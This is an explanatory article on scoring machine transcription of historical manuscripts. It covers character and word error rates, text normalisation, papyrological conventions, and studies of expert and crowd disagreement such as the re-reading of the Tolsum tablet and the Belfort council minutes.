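# Evaluating machine transcription of historical manuscripts when experts disagree

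## What a transcription is and how its errors are counted

A transcription is a typed copy of a handwritten text. Scholars have long made transcriptions by eye, and handwritten text recognition (HTR) software makes them from images of the pages. To judge the software, researchers usually take a human transcription of some of the same pages, called the reference transcription or ground truth, treat it as correct, and count the places where the machine's version differs. This works well while the machine is much less accurate than the person. Once the two are about equally accurate, the count is harder to interpret, because careful readers of old handwriting also disagree with one another, and a difference may be an error in the reference.

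Archives want HTR because they own far more writing than anyone will ever type out. Vidal, Toselli and colleagues (2023) write in *End-to-End Page-Level Assessment of Handwritten Text Recognition* that libraries and archives hold billions of historical manuscripts, and that many of those already photographed still cannot be searched because a photograph contains no words that a computer can look up. Greek papyri are an extreme case. Repushko and Chepel (2026) report in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* that collections hold between 1 and 1.5 million excavated fragments, and that scholars have published less than 10% of them in more than a century. A single edition takes weeks and often months.

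HTR can save a lot of time. Historians at Southampton used it on about 100,000 pages of English port books, which record ships and cargoes from 1565 onwards. In the University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (2026), the lead researcher, Craig Lambert, says that the work would have taken years without AI and still needed manual checking. For other collections, the main benefit is search. The Hunt Institute, which holds botanical archives, has made more than 89,000 pages searchable, and keyword searches now find papers that their titles and catalogue entries would never have revealed.

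### How software reads a page

HTR systems come in two main designs. One is the specialised recogniser, which is trained only to read text, often in one script or even one writer's hand. The Dutch National Archives has used a specialised recogniser called Loghi since 2023. *Automatic text recognition "Loghi"*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes how it works. One program looks for baselines, the invisible lines on which handwriting sits, by predicting which pixels of the scan belong to a baseline. The software then cuts out each line of writing as a strip. A second program, trained on many such strips paired with their transcriptions, turns each strip into characters. Staff produce the training pairs by running the software and correcting its output by hand.

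A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes an image and an instruction, such as a request to transcribe the page, and answers in text. It builds the answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the image and the text it has produced so far. It appeals to archives because they don't have to prepare training pages first. Many commercial HTR systems need transcribed pages in the handwriting they will transcribe, whereas the Hunt Institute uses one general model for letters, field notebooks and journals.

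Specialised recognisers and vision-language models overlap in how they work. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared a specialised recogniser, TrOCR, with a vision-language model, Qwen, on eighteenth-century print. TrOCR, like Qwen, generates its text one piece at a time. The researchers trained Qwen further on lines of historical text and gave it single lines to read, so that both systems had the same task. Some specialised systems read a whole page without first finding the lines. The lasting difference is that a vision-language model has been trained on a great deal of general language, so it can supply a likely word where the ink is unclear.

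### Two correct transcriptions of one word

Medieval scribes abbreviated heavily. In a Parisian Bible now at the Louvre Abu Dhabi, the Latin word *super* ("over") appears as a long s, a u, and a p with a stroke through its tail, a common sign for "per". Either ſuꝑ or super is a correct transcription, and Guéville and Wrisley print both in *Transcribing medieval manuscripts for machine learning*. The first is a diplomatic transcription, which keeps the spelling, abbreviations and errors of the original. The second is a normalised transcription, which expands abbreviations or regularises spelling and punctuation.

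Whether a project normalises the text or preserves its abbreviations depends on how the transcription will be used. A reader searching a library's collection will type "super" and needs the normalised form. Guéville and Wrisley study the habits of individual scribes, for which the abbreviations are the evidence, so they use about 40 special characters to preserve them. Recording fine detail can distract human transcribers. Guéville and Wrisley cite two editors of Chaucer, Peter Robinson and Elizabeth Solopova, who reported in 1993 that transcribers concentrating on a few variant letter shapes missed gross errors elsewhere.

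The labels are unreliable. In Menota, an archive of medieval Nordic texts, a "diplomatic" transcription expands the abbreviations, and the version that keeps them is called "facsimile". Software cannot learn from examples that follow conflicting conventions, so a French team launched a project called CATMuS in 2022. *32000 medieval manuscripts transcribed using ai* (2026) reports that the team gathered specialists' existing transcriptions of all or part of 300 manuscripts, about 200,000 lines, and edited them to follow one standard.

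A recogniser can learn to output normalised text directly, but Clérice, Bawden and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin*, argue against transcribing and normalising in one step. If such a system outputs a wrong word, the reader cannot tell whether it misread the letters or read them correctly and expanded an abbreviation wrongly. They therefore use one system to transcribe the text with its abbreviations in place and a second model to normalise the result, so that readers can inspect the intermediate text.

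In some cases, normalising also has no single right answer. Clérice and colleagues give the example of the Old French abbreviation *mlt* in a text whose scribe elsewhere writes both *molt* and *moult*, so either expansion is defensible. In a charter, the "S." of *S. Parisiensis* could be Stephanus or Severinus, and they recommend leaving the initial unexpanded.

### Character and word error rates

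The usual score is the character error rate (CER). A program finds the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other, a quantity known as the Levenshtein or edit distance, and divides it by the length of the reference:

$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of substituted characters, *D* the number of characters missing from the output, *I* the number of extra characters in the output, and *N* the number of characters in the reference, spaces included. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with whole words:

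$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S_w + D_w + I_w}{N_w}$$

For example, the reference for an entry in an account book might be "Paid 15 li. to Mooss", where "li." abbreviates the Latin for pounds, and the machine's output "Paid 16 li. to Moose". Two of the 20 characters are wrong, so the CER is 10%. Two of the five words are wrong, so the WER is 40%. WER is normally higher because one wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong. Neither rate shows that the errors are in the sum and the payee, the two things a historian would want from the entry.

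Both rates can exceed 100%, because an output can contain more errors than the reference has characters. Scoring the normalised "super" against the diplomatic ſuꝑ gives four errors (two substituted letters and two extra ones) over three characters, so a correct reading has a CER of 133%. When Clérice and colleagues asked Llama 3, a general language model, to normalise medieval text, its CER was 139.9%, against 6.7% for the model they had trained for the purpose. Vidal and colleagues warn for this reason against defining accuracy as 100% minus the error rate. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) does define it that way, and notes that accuracy can then be negative.

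Some researchers change the formula instead. *GutenOCR* (2026) divides by the length of the longer text, which keeps the score between 0 and 100%. Suppose a system reads a 20-character line perfectly and then adds 20 invented characters. Both scores are called CER, but the usual formula gives 100% and this one gives 50%.

### What the scorer removes before counting

Scorers usually tidy both texts before comparing them, and how they do this affects the score. A strict score counts every difference, while a modified score ignores capitals and punctuation. If a second system reads the same entry as "paid 16 li to Moose", the strict score counts the small p and the missing full stop as errors, but the modified score does not.

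| Rule | Reference as scored | Output as scored | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every difference counts | Paid 15 li. to Mooss | paid 16 li to Moose | 20% | 80% |
| Capitals ignored | paid 15 li. to mooss | paid 16 li to moose | 15% | 60% |
| Capitals and punctuation ignored | paid 15 li to mooss | paid 16 li to moose | 10.5% | 40% |
| Letters only, no spaces or digits | paidlitomooss | paidlitomoose | 7.7% | none |

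The letters-only rule in the last row removes the wrong sum, so on an English account book it would hide the worst error on the line. Repushko and Chepel use a rule of this kind for Greek papyri, where it doesn't cause this problem because Greek scribes wrote numbers with letters, which the rule keeps.

Looser rules can raise the score. The first system's output, "Paid 16 li. to Moose", has a strict CER of 10% and a modified CER of 10.5%, because deleting the full stop leaves the same two errors in 19 characters instead of 20.

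Differences that readers can't see can also count as errors. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows an é to be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a program comparing them directly finds two errors. Scorers therefore convert both texts to one form, though not all choose the same one. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) uses NFC, which joins letter and accent, and also removes the formatting codes that some models add to their answers. *GutenOCR* uses NFKC, which also turns a long s into an ordinary s. Vesalainen and colleagues keep the long s, capitals and punctuation, and unify only spaces and dashes, so a modernised long s would count as an error under their rule but not under NFKC.

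The rule for which differences count as errors often follows from the purpose. The *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) lowercases everything and drops punctuation because its intended use is search, where indexes commonly do the same, but it still treats é and e as different letters. The choice is harder for scripts with variant letter forms. *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?* (2026) merges several forms of the letters alef and hamza, on the ground that they are ambiguous in historical handwriting, and this lowers the CER by several points compared with removing the vowel marks alone. *Ancient-Bench* (2026), a test of reading ancient Chinese inscriptions and manuscripts, does not merge simplified and traditional characters, because telling the variants apart is part of the difficulty it is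 meant to measure.

*When Simpler Is Better* (2026), a study of medieval Latin manuscripts, scored three systems under three different rules for preparing the texts. The systems kept the same ranking, and no score moved by more than three percentage points. The best system's CER was 35.1% on the raw text, 35.4% after the scorers unified Unicode forms and capitals, and 33.6% once they also removed punctuation. Rankings within a single study may well be safe, then, because every system faces the same rule, but comparisons between studies are not. Three points is little beside a CER of 35%, but Vesalainen and colleagues measured 0.6% for Qwen and 1.05% for TrOCR, and a three-point change would be much larger than the gap between them. Two published error rates are comparable only if the scorers prepared the texts in the same way. The Arabic study reports raw and normalised scores side by side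 for this reason.

### Line order and averages

Errors in reading order can raise the error rate more than any of these choices. Vidal and colleagues show part of a page by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, with notes in two columns. The software recognized every word correctly but read straight across both columns. Because edit distance requires words to match in sequence, the scoring program found only 13 matches and counted 13 substitutions, four insertions and four deletions, giving a WER of 70%.

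Older laboratory tests avoided the problem by giving the software lines that someone had already separated. A score from such a test and a score from whole pages measure different things, even if the rules for capitals and punctuation agree. For whole pages Vidal and colleagues propose reporting a second figure beside the WER, the bag-of-words WER, which ignores order:

$$\mathrm{bWER} = \frac{1}{2N_w}\left(|N_w - M_w| + \sum_{v} |f(v) - g(v)|\right)$$

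Here *N<sub>w</sub>* and *M<sub>w</sub>* are the numbers of words in the reference and the output, and *f(v)* and *g(v)* are the number of times the word *v* occurs in each. In the account-book entry, the output lacks "15" and "Mooss" and has "16" and "Moose" instead. Dividing these four differences by twice five words gives 40%, the same as the ordinary WER. On the Bentham page, the bag-of-words figure drops to zero. In their experiments, the two measures nearly coincided whenever the lines were in the right order, so a gap between them points to a fault in the layout.

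The order-free score, bWER, misses errors that only change the order of words. If a machine's only error is to swap the sums owed by two people in a list, every word is still present and the bWER is zero.

The CER for a set of documents also depends on how it is averaged. If a page of 2,000 characters has 20 errors and a label of 100 characters has 30, pooling the characters, as Repushko and Chepel do, gives a CER of 2.4%. Averaging the two documents' own rates, as *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* does, gives 15.5%. A few very bad pages can dominate the second kind of average, particularly if a model gets stuck repeating text. The Arabic, English and French comparison therefore adds a median and a mean that caps each page's CER at 100%.

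### Marks for doubtful, lost and expanded letters

An expert's edition contains more than letters. Since a meeting at Leiden in 1931, editors of papyri and inscriptions have largely shared one set of signs for the state of a text, and Papyri.info, the main online collection of edited papyri, lists its version:

- A dot under a letter marks it as damaged, ambiguous out of context or otherwise uncertain.
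- Square brackets enclose text that is lost. Letters inside them are the editor's restoration, and dots inside them stand for letters that nobody can restore.
- Round brackets enclose the letters that an editor has added to expand an abbreviation.

Much of this is not on the papyrus, and Repushko and Chepel argue that a recogniser which returned it would be "doing philology, not recognition". Their example is a letter from a man called Apion to his father, in which the edition prints the name Serenilla as Σε[ρηνί]λλαν, with four letters restored. Their procedure first puts a single gap sign in place of whatever the editor supplied. It then drops accents, capitals, punctuation and word spaces, since the scribe wrote without them. This leaves σε□λλαν, and the scorer compares only those six letters with the machine's output. The gap sign does not affect the score, and it is the same whether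 one letter or half a line is missing.

Most scoring removes the marks in a similar way. *Ancient-Bench* instead keeps its signs for undeciphered and unrecognisable characters and treats each as one unit, so an output can match the reference by marking an illegible character in the same place.

Repushko and Chepel treat dotted letters differently from bracketed ones. They delete the dot and keep the letter since, they argue, there is ink on the papyrus and a recogniser will produce something for it. A letter that the editor doubted then counts as much in the score as an unmistakable one, and a machine that reads it differently is charged a full error. Repushko and Chepel expect real errors to be concentrated in these letters. Their own recogniser, Anagnostes, has a CER of 12% on clearly written lines and 21% on abraded ones.

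## How experts read difficult documents and why they disagree

Editors put a dot under a letter to mark doubt about it, but the dot does not show the reason for the doubt. The surviving ink may match no known form of the letter, or it may suit several letters equally well. Herbert Youtie, who edited papyri at the University of Michigan, explains in *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri* (1966) that editors print letters they cannot identify by shape because they also go by what the text must mean.

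### Reading by prediction

On a torn or rubbed papyrus, Youtie argues, looking harder at each letter gets the editor only part of the way. The rest of the work goes in a cycle:

1. The editor reads whatever is clear.
2. From those words, the editor works out what the scribe probably meant and predicts the wording of a passage that has so far resisted.
3. The editor goes back to that passage and checks whether the traces of ink could be those letters. If they could, the prediction becomes a reading. If not, the editor drops it and tries another.
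4. Each new reading can change the editor's idea of the whole text, and words that seemed secure may then need revising. The work ends when the writing and the sense fit each other.

Youtie thinks that all reading works like this, and that people reading a newspaper predict too fast to notice. Some documents can't be read any other way. In an earlier lecture, *The Papyrologist* (1963), Youtie quotes the historian Claire Préaux on tax receipts that scribes wrote on potsherds at Thebes in Egypt. The scribes expected their reader to be an official who knew the formula, so they shrank a word to almost nothing if its position made it obvious. Someone copying such a receipt letter by letter would miss words that the official would have read at once.

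Experts supply likely words from context, much as a vision-language model does. They guard against inventing text by checking those words against the ink, but this doesn't always work. Youtie points out that the same process produces both true and false readings. An editor who has the wrong idea of what the scribe was writing will predict the wrong words, and some of them will still seem to fit the traces.

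One of his examples is a papyrus at Heidelberg. Its first editor published it in 1929 as a list of religious festivals, each with a number of days, and suggested that a temple had used it to calculate a priest's pay for walking in processions. The list seemed to confirm that the government subsidised priests. In 1951 a scholar studied a photograph of the papyrus closely and found that two of the six supposed festival names were ordinary Greek phrases, and that the days listed were those on which nobody worked. The papyrus records when an apprentice to a goldsmith or silversmith was in the workshop and when he was idle. The 1929 editor had been unable to make sense of the first six lines, in hindsight a sign that the reading was wrong.

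Experts have disagreed even more widely about inscribed metal sheets from the Roman baths at Bath. Laudator Temporis Acti (2013), a classics blog, reprints a note by the essayist A. C. Benson about one sheet that three professors had read. One found a record of a lady's cure by the waters, another a curse on a man for stealing a tablecloth, and the third a monastic inscription on the death of a lame bell-ringer. That story may have been embellished, but another case is better documented. Roger Tomlin's *Voices from the Sacred Spring* describes a piece of lead that nobody could decipher for more than twenty years, until E. W. B. Nicholson, the head of Oxford's Bodleian Library, published it as a letter from a clergyman called Vinisius to a lady called Nigra. Tomlin eventually showed that Nicholson had read both sides upside down.

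Youtie's account also implies that a text without dots may be wrong. The absence of dots shows that the editor felt sure, but Youtie says that texts editors printed as obviously correct have many times turned out to be partly or wholly false. A passage full of dots is probably closer to a reconstruction than a reading, though it may still be right.

Editors also disagree about where the dots belong. According to Youtie, anyone who checks another person's transcription against the papyrus finds this, and it is "not possible to agree with oneself from one day to another". He thinks the choice depends partly on the editor's personality. When two readers agree on the words but differ over the dots, he gives more weight to the agreement. Repushko and Chepel's scoring rule ignores the dots and so discards information about doubt, but if Youtie is right, that information was never very consistent.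 He draws on long experience and gives no figures. Measured rates of disagreement come from studies in which two people transcribe the same page.

### Papyrologists at work

Unlike Youtie, who described his own thinking, Tarte (2012) filmed other experts at work for *Interpreting Textual Artefacts*. They were papyrologists working on a Roman stylus tablet and specialists in ancient Iran working on clay tablets in Proto-Elamite, an undeciphered script. A stylus tablet is a wooden board with a shallow hollow that once held wax, which people wrote on by scratching it with a pointed tool. The wax has usually perished, so only the scratches that reached the wood remain. These scratches vary in depth, the woodgrain obscures them, and a reused tablet may carry two overlapping texts.

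Tarte found that the experts used their hands and voices as well as their eyes. They tilted tablets under a low light to move the shadows in the scratches, and traced letters to identify them. In one session a papyrologist spelled out a name letter by letter, pronounced it "Quedretus", and wondered aloud whether it was Quadratus, a real Roman name, with A in place of E. The experts also checked words against their neighbours, as people do in a crossword. One objected that if the next word was *quem*, there should not be a D before it unless the phrase was *ad quem* ("to whom"), and a colleague replied that a legal text would contain that sort of phrase.

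Tarte cites work by psychologists who measured a related effect in ordinary readers. When print is degraded, knowing a word strengthens a reader's perception of the letters that would complete it. This helps people read damaged text, but presumably also makes them more likely to see words that are not there.

Experts could not always explain their judgements. In the same sessions, one papyrologist was certain that a text was much earlier than the fourth century, although he had just accepted a letter whose shape belonged to that century. When asked why, he replied "Good question!" Tarte compares this with experiments in which people copy out strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They later recognise new strings that obey the rules more often than chance, and attribute this to intuition or familiarity. An expert who can't explain a judgement may therefore still be right, but colleagues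 can't check the reasoning behind it.

Tarte also worked on software to record how scholars reach a reading. *Digitizing the Act of Papyrological Interpretation* (2010) describes the software, which treats an interpretation as a network of small judgements, any of which may change. The designers decided against attaching probabilities to these judgements because probability calculations usually assume that all the alternatives are known. An editor hesitating between E and L can give odds for those two letters, but not for an A that nobody has suggested yet.

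Tarte's evidence on papyrologists comes from three sessions totalling four hours, with two to five people present. It shows what experts do but gives little indication of how often it succeeds. However, scholars had regarded the text of the tablet being studied as settled since 1917.

### The ox that disappeared

Groot Tolsum was an artificial mound in Friesland, in the northern Netherlands, where people lived in Roman times. Labourers digging away its fertile soil found a piece of a wooden writing tablet, about 12 by 14 centimetres, which reached the Fries Museum in Leeuwarden in 1914. C. W. Vollgraff, a professor at Groningen, published the text in 1917. He read it as a contract in which Gargilius Secundus bought an ox for 115 sesterces from a local man called Stelus, with two centurions as witnesses.

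A Roman contract from so far beyond the frontier was a sensation. According to *Exit bos frisica, The Tolsum tablet and Roman law* (2009), Vollgraff's text became the standard for every later edition, including the one in FIRA, a collection of Roman legal documents. Galestin (2009), in the Groninger Instituut voor Archeologie's *Paleo-aktueel 20*, adds that many books and articles on Roman trade and law referred to it. The sale also suited Friesland's reputation for cows and what people already believed about its past. According to the Fries Museum's *the tolsum writing-tablet*, it seemed to confirm trade between Frisians and Romans, and it fitted the story of the taxes in cow hides that drove the Frisians to revolt in AD 28.

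The date was a problem from the beginning. Romans named each year after its two consuls, and Vollgraff read the names as Caius Fufius and Gnaeus Minicius. No list of consuls pairs those two. After much hesitation he chose AD 116, when Minicius held the office. Later scholars had other kinds of doubts, which Galestin describes, but none of them produced a new text. J. Bos thought that a Frisian had carried the tablet home from Nijmegen or Xanten. E. Slob suspected a forgery, until radiocarbon dating showed that the wood was Roman. J. Bogaers questioned both the translation and the findspot.

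Galestin wanted to settle the date. Three-dimensional scans were no help, but greatly enlarged digital photographs showed that Vollgraff had mistaken an *e* for an *n* and read "Geminus" as "Gn Minicius". The text therefore named only one consul, Caius Fufius Geminus, who held office in AD 29. Galestin needed specialists to get any further, and Klaas Worp in Leiden and Alan Bowman and Roger Tomlin in Oxford took on the tablet. According to eSAD, the Oxford project that supplied the images, they too were looking for a clearer date. They ended up reading more than half the letters differently.

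| Part of the tablet | Vollgraff, 1917 | New reading, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | *Gargilius Secundus* | *caro iulia secundae* (Carus, slave of Iulia Secunda) |
| End of line 4 | *bovem* (an ox) | *ad quem* (to whom) |
| Line 5 | *emi teste Cesidio* (I bought, with Cesidius as witness) | *ea res pertinebi[t]* (this matter pertains) |
| Last name on the front | Duerretus, a veteran | Quadratus, an interpreter or go-between |
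| First witness on the back | Titus Cesdius, of the Legio Victrix | Titus Cassius, tribune of the fifth legion |
| Date | 9 September 116 | 23 February 29 |

The tablet is an acknowledgement of a debt. In *The « Frisian Ox Sale »*, Bowman, Tomlin and Worp (2009) translate it to mean that someone whose name is lost has apparently borrowed from a slave of Iulia Secunda and must repay her, or whoever the matter concerns, on the day that person asks. The editors put question marks against both "from" and "her". *Exit bos frisica* connects the provision for repaying whoever the matter concerns with a Roman business practice in which a creditor could transfer a debt by handing over the document that recorded it.

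De la Flor, Jirotka and colleagues filmed the team and reconstructed how it reached the new text (*Transforming Scholarly Practice*, 2010). One shape recurs all over the tablet. Vollgraff had read it as E every time except once, on the back, where he read A. That exception led the scholars to re-examine all the others. Writers of that period normally made an E with two upright strokes, and the tablet has clear examples of that form. And if the recurring shape was not an A, the text had hardly any As, which is not credible in Latin. But the shape looked like an A from the fourth century, some three hundred years too late. The team kept the early date, read the shape as A, and concluded that this form of the letter was older than anyone had known.

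The scholars then revised other words. One of them had noticed that the first letters of *teste* ("witness") looked like an odd R, which gave *res* ("matter"). The leftover letters, which Vollgraff had read as TE, became PE and joined the next word. Line 5 now mentioned neither a witness nor a purchase, so there was less reason to look for an ox in line 4.

The photographs showed the tablet under light from different directions, which imitates tilting it by hand, and image processing could make the woodgrain less visible. Projecting the results on a large screen let several people point at the same scratch. Galestin would probably not have found Geminus without enlarged photographs. The change from E to A seems to have depended less on the images, because Vollgraff had seen that shape clearly and had once even read it correctly. The team was suspicious of his inconsistency and knew Roman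 handwriting better, since scholars in 1917 had far fewer tablets to compare. De la Flor and colleagues also conclude that what mattered most for the group's work did not depend on sophisticated visualisation. Still, the scholars were looking at the new pictures when they had the new ideas, so the films can't show how much each contributed.

Some of the new text is provisional. Bowman and colleagues put question marks against the slave's name, the day of the month and the name of the Batavian soldier who signed as a witness, and they leave the place name blank in their translation. An annotated bibliography in *Worp (Klaas A.)*, a page in the CODECS database for Celtic studies, calls the whole transcription tentative. It reports that the reading of one witness's name, Caturix, is secure but that the reading of the place, "giricaemium", is not. *Tolsum writing tablet*, a page on the ancient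 history website Livius, adds that the word might be a tribe's name and that the Batavian may have been named Miunnius or Marcus Junnius.

Historians have begun to build on this reading anyway. Galestin suggests that Giricaemium was Winsum, a village about five kilometres from Tolsum with many Roman finds, and argues that Romans and Frisians were doing business again within a year of the revolt. Livius goes further and judges that Tacitus was probably unfair to the emperor Tiberius when he wrote that Tiberius accepted the loss of Frisian territory. Both the museum and Livius give the day as 23 February, without the editors' question mark. The year is more certain. One of the scholars on film objected that the F of Fufius looked more like an H with a stroke on top, and wondered why only one consul was named, but the name belongs to a known consul, unlike the pair Vollgraff read. The findspot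 is a weaker basis for these arguments, because if somebody brought the tablet to Tolsum later, it is poor evidence for Friesland in AD 29.

### Strokes, letters, conventions and gaps

Readers can transcribe the same line differently because they see different strokes. *Inscriptions*, a survey of finds from Roman Britain, describes a worn surface with a diagonal mark at the start of each of the first two lines. If somebody cut those marks deliberately, each could be an A. But the third line starts with two such marks, which would make an M that the wording does not need, so all of them may be accidental scratches.

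Disputes over a reading can affect historical conclusions. In 1952 editors published a set of Egyptian census returns in which one household included a son whose age they read as 16 and whose mother was not the householder's wife. The wife had children both older and younger than him, so the householder seemed to have had two wives at once. That would have supported the Greek historian Diodorus, who wrote that ordinary Egyptians could be polygamous, against Herodotus, who wrote that they were not. Youtie reports that re-examining the rubbed numeral two years later showed that the son was 36. He was the eldest by eight years, and presumably the child of an earlier marriage.

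Readers can also agree on the strokes and disagree about which letter they make, as Vollgraff and the Oxford team did over E and A. The argument then depends on how the same writer made other letters and what was usual at the time, so better lighting of the object may not help.

A third difference comes from editorial conventions, not from the object. The new Tolsum text begins *caro iulia secundae* in CODECS's *FIRA 3 137*, while Livius prints CARO IVLIAe SECVNDAE. Latin grammar requires *Iuliae*, and the small *e* is the letter the scribe left out. CODECS likewise keeps the scribe's *redere*, where a dictionary has *reddere* ("to give back"). Nobody disagrees about what is on the wood, but a scoring program would count the extra letter as an error.

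Finally, editors fill gaps differently. The first word on the Tolsum tablet, *caro*, may be a complete name, Carus, or the end of a longer one that began on another piece. Galestin suggests something like Androcarus, and CODECS notes that Celtic names such as Andecarus exist. The debtor's name and the description of the debt are entirely lost.

Three of these disagreements have factual answers. The scribe either made a stroke or did not, meant one letter or another by it, and wrote particular words in the part that is now missing. There may be no way to find out what the missing words were. Roman contracts of this kind carried the text twice, on separate leaves, so a second leaf from Tolsum could have settled the slave's name, but only one has survived. Disagreements about conventions have no factual answer, because no discovery about the tablet could show that *iulia* is a better transcription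 than *Iuliae*. One can only check whether an editor followed his or her stated rule. Disagreements about abbreviations can be of either kind. Whether to print the expansion is a choice, but Youtie notes that transcribers sometimes mistakenly find an abbreviation where the scribe intended none.

Youtie insisted that disputed writing still has a correct reading. He attacked an article about a papyrus in Cairo that one expert had dated to AD 307 and another to 310. Its argument was that the date was illegible because neither expert could see the other's reading, and that historians should work it out from the church historian Eusebius. Youtie replied that disagreement between two people doesn't show that a text is illegible, since both may be wrong and a third may yet read it. Similarly, for fifty years nobody had managed to read a few words in an edict of the Roman prince Germanicus, yet nobody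 had called them illegible.

That much seems right. His further claim that every skilled reader will see a true reading is harder to accept, because he also holds that anyone who persistently fails to see it lacks the necessary skill. If both claims were true, no disagreement could count against a reading. Agreement is also weak evidence when readers have copied one another. The later editions of the Tolsum text reprinted Vollgraff's version, so for most of the twentieth century the consensus on the ox rested largely on one man's examination of the wood. Evidence from outside the writing, such as the list of consuls, can sometimes show which reader is wrong.

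None of this gives an error rate. Youtie reports that by 1962 the published corrections to papyrus editions filled three volumes and 1,100 pages, but some were only proposals, and he does not say how many readings had stood up. Mistakes are also corrected only if somebody rereads the document, and he counted at most thirty professional papyrologists in the world. The Tolsum tablet was re-examined because it was famous and its date mattered, so the same mistake in a dull receipt might never have been corrected. The tablet was also exceptionally hard to read, and expert transcriptions of ordinary letters and registers are therefore probably much more reliable than its history suggests.

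## What happens when two people transcribe the same page

The direct way to measure disagreement is to have two people transcribe the same page independently and run a scoring program on the two results. The program has to treat one text as the reference, but the choice hardly matters, because turning A's text into B's takes as many changes as the reverse and only the length in the denominator differs. The resulting CER includes typing slips and differences of convention as well as real disputes about what the scribe wrote, but it leaves out any mistake that both people made.

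### Two specialists and an Arabic treatise

*ATHAAR* (El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues, 2026), a collection of transcribed scientific manuscripts in medieval Arabic, provides one of the few recent measurements. Most of the manuscripts are copies of an astronomical treatise that al-Bīrūnī wrote around 1035. The two transcribers were native speakers of Arabic with expertise in medieval manuscripts, and they followed a written guide to diplomatic transcription. Under its rules, they were to type only what the scribe wrote, add no vowel signs that the scribe had left out, skip tables, diagrams and marginal notes, and put a tag in place of anything illegible.

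Each annotator first transcribed eight practice pages, which an expert in Arabic philology corrected. Both then independently transcribed the same four pages, one from each of four copies of the treatise. Before scoring, the researchers removed extra spaces and special characters.

| Copy | Script | Lines | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 12th century | Naskh | 33 | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Berlin, 19th century | Nasta'liq | 27 | 2.4% | 9.2% |
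| London, 12th century | Naskh | 31 | 4.5% | 20.5% |
| Paris, 12th century | Naskh | 36 | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| All four | | 127 | 2.6% | 11.7% |

The annotators differed on roughly one word in nine, and on one in five in the London copy. The script is a poor guide to difficulty. Naskh is a clear, rounded bookhand and Nasta'liq a sloping Iranian style, but the lowest and highest disagreement rates both come from Naskh. El Jamiy and colleagues conclude that the individual scribe and the condition of the page also matter.

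Most of the disputed words probably differ by a single character, because the WER is four and a half times the CER. A word in this treatise averages a little over four letters, or about five characters with the space after it, so the WER would be about five times the CER if every disputed character were in a different word.

That fits the examples in the paper's appendix. Several Arabic letters share one basic shape and differ only in the dots above or below it. Scribes often left the dots out, so the annotators had to choose a letter from the context. The other example is a string of digits in unusual forms that even an expert could read in more than one way. In both cases the annotators could see the same strokes and still disagree about the character, as Vollgraff and the Oxford team did over the Tolsum tablet. Digits make up less than 2% of the text, so disputes over them have little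 effect on the CER, but they can matter a lot because the chapter is about the distances and sizes of the heavenly bodies.

El Jamiy and colleagues attribute these cases to ambiguity in the manuscripts, not to annotator error. But they don't count them, so we can't tell how much of the 2.6% comes from ambiguous writing and how much from inattention. Sending the disputed words back to both annotators would have helped separate the two, because people usually correct a slip once someone points it out.

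The annotators also knew the text, an advantage many transcribers lack. All four pages come from the opening of the same chapter, so they contain nearly the same words. The practice pages came from six other copies of that chapter, and the project used a critical edition of it as the reference text. If Youtie is right that people read difficult writing by predicting it, two readers who know the text will tend to make the same predictions. They would probably have disagreed more about an unfamiliar letter or account book. Even so, 2.6% is far below the CER of the best model El Jamiy and colleagues tested, which was at least 16%.

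### A crowd and a set of council minutes

Disagreement can be much greater when a project is open to anyone. The archives of Belfort, a town in eastern France, hold 18,500 pages of council documents written between 1790 and 1946. *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (Tarride, Faine and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign in which 87 people transcribed lines from a random sample of 616 of these pages. The resulting dataset has 24,105 lines, 37% of which were transcribed independently by two people.

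The paper gives no average CER between the two people, but the way the researchers divided their data shows how the disagreement was spread. They put lines on which both people agreed exactly into one set and lines with a CER above zero but below 5% into another. About 8,900 lines had two human transcriptions, so the proportions are roughly these:

- On 32% of the lines, the two people typed exactly the same thing.
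- On 25%, they differed by less than 5%.
- On the other 43%, they differed by 5% or more, which is at least one character in twenty.

Some of this disagreement had causes other than the handwriting. Unlike the Arabic guide, the Belfort guide asked people to normalise the text by correcting spelling, expanding abbreviations, and restoring capitals and punctuation, so two people could read a line identically and still transcribe it differently. Tarride and colleagues list difficult handwriting as one main cause of low agreement, along with poor images, places where the software had merged several lines, and people who did not follow the guide. Some left lines unfinished, and others typed question marks for words they could not read.

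The researchers wanted one transcription of each line to train a recogniser. They used a method called ROVER, short for Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction, which an engineer had devised in 1997 for combining the outputs of speech recognition systems. It originally voted on words, but the Belfort team applied it to characters:

1. The program lines up all the transcriptions so that matching characters stand in the same column. If a transcription lacks a character that others have, the program puts a gap there.
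2. In each column, the most common entry wins. A gap can win too, and the character then disappears.
3. The winners, joined together, form the consensus text.

With only two transcriptions, every difference is a tie. Tarride and colleagues therefore added readings by two recognisers, DAN and PyLaia, which gave the twice-transcribed lines four votes. They print all four readings of one line, which ends with the date of a law:

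| Reader | End of the line |
|---|---|
| First person | des 7 brumaires au 9 |
| Second person | du 7 Brumaire an 9 |
| DAN | des77 Brumaire an 9 |
| PyLaia | des brumaire au 9 |

The vote removes the extra *s* on *brumaires* and the second 7, which have only one vote each. It keeps the first 7, which PyLaia missed, but leaves *an* and *au* tied at two votes each. Brumaire was a month in the French Revolutionary calendar, and *an 9* means "year 9", so the second person was probably right. Tarride and colleagues deliberately chose this line as an example, but the version they give as correct is open to dispute. It has *au 9*, and it keeps the old spelling *Jeaugeage* at the start of the line, where their guide seems to require the modern *jaugeage* ("gauging").

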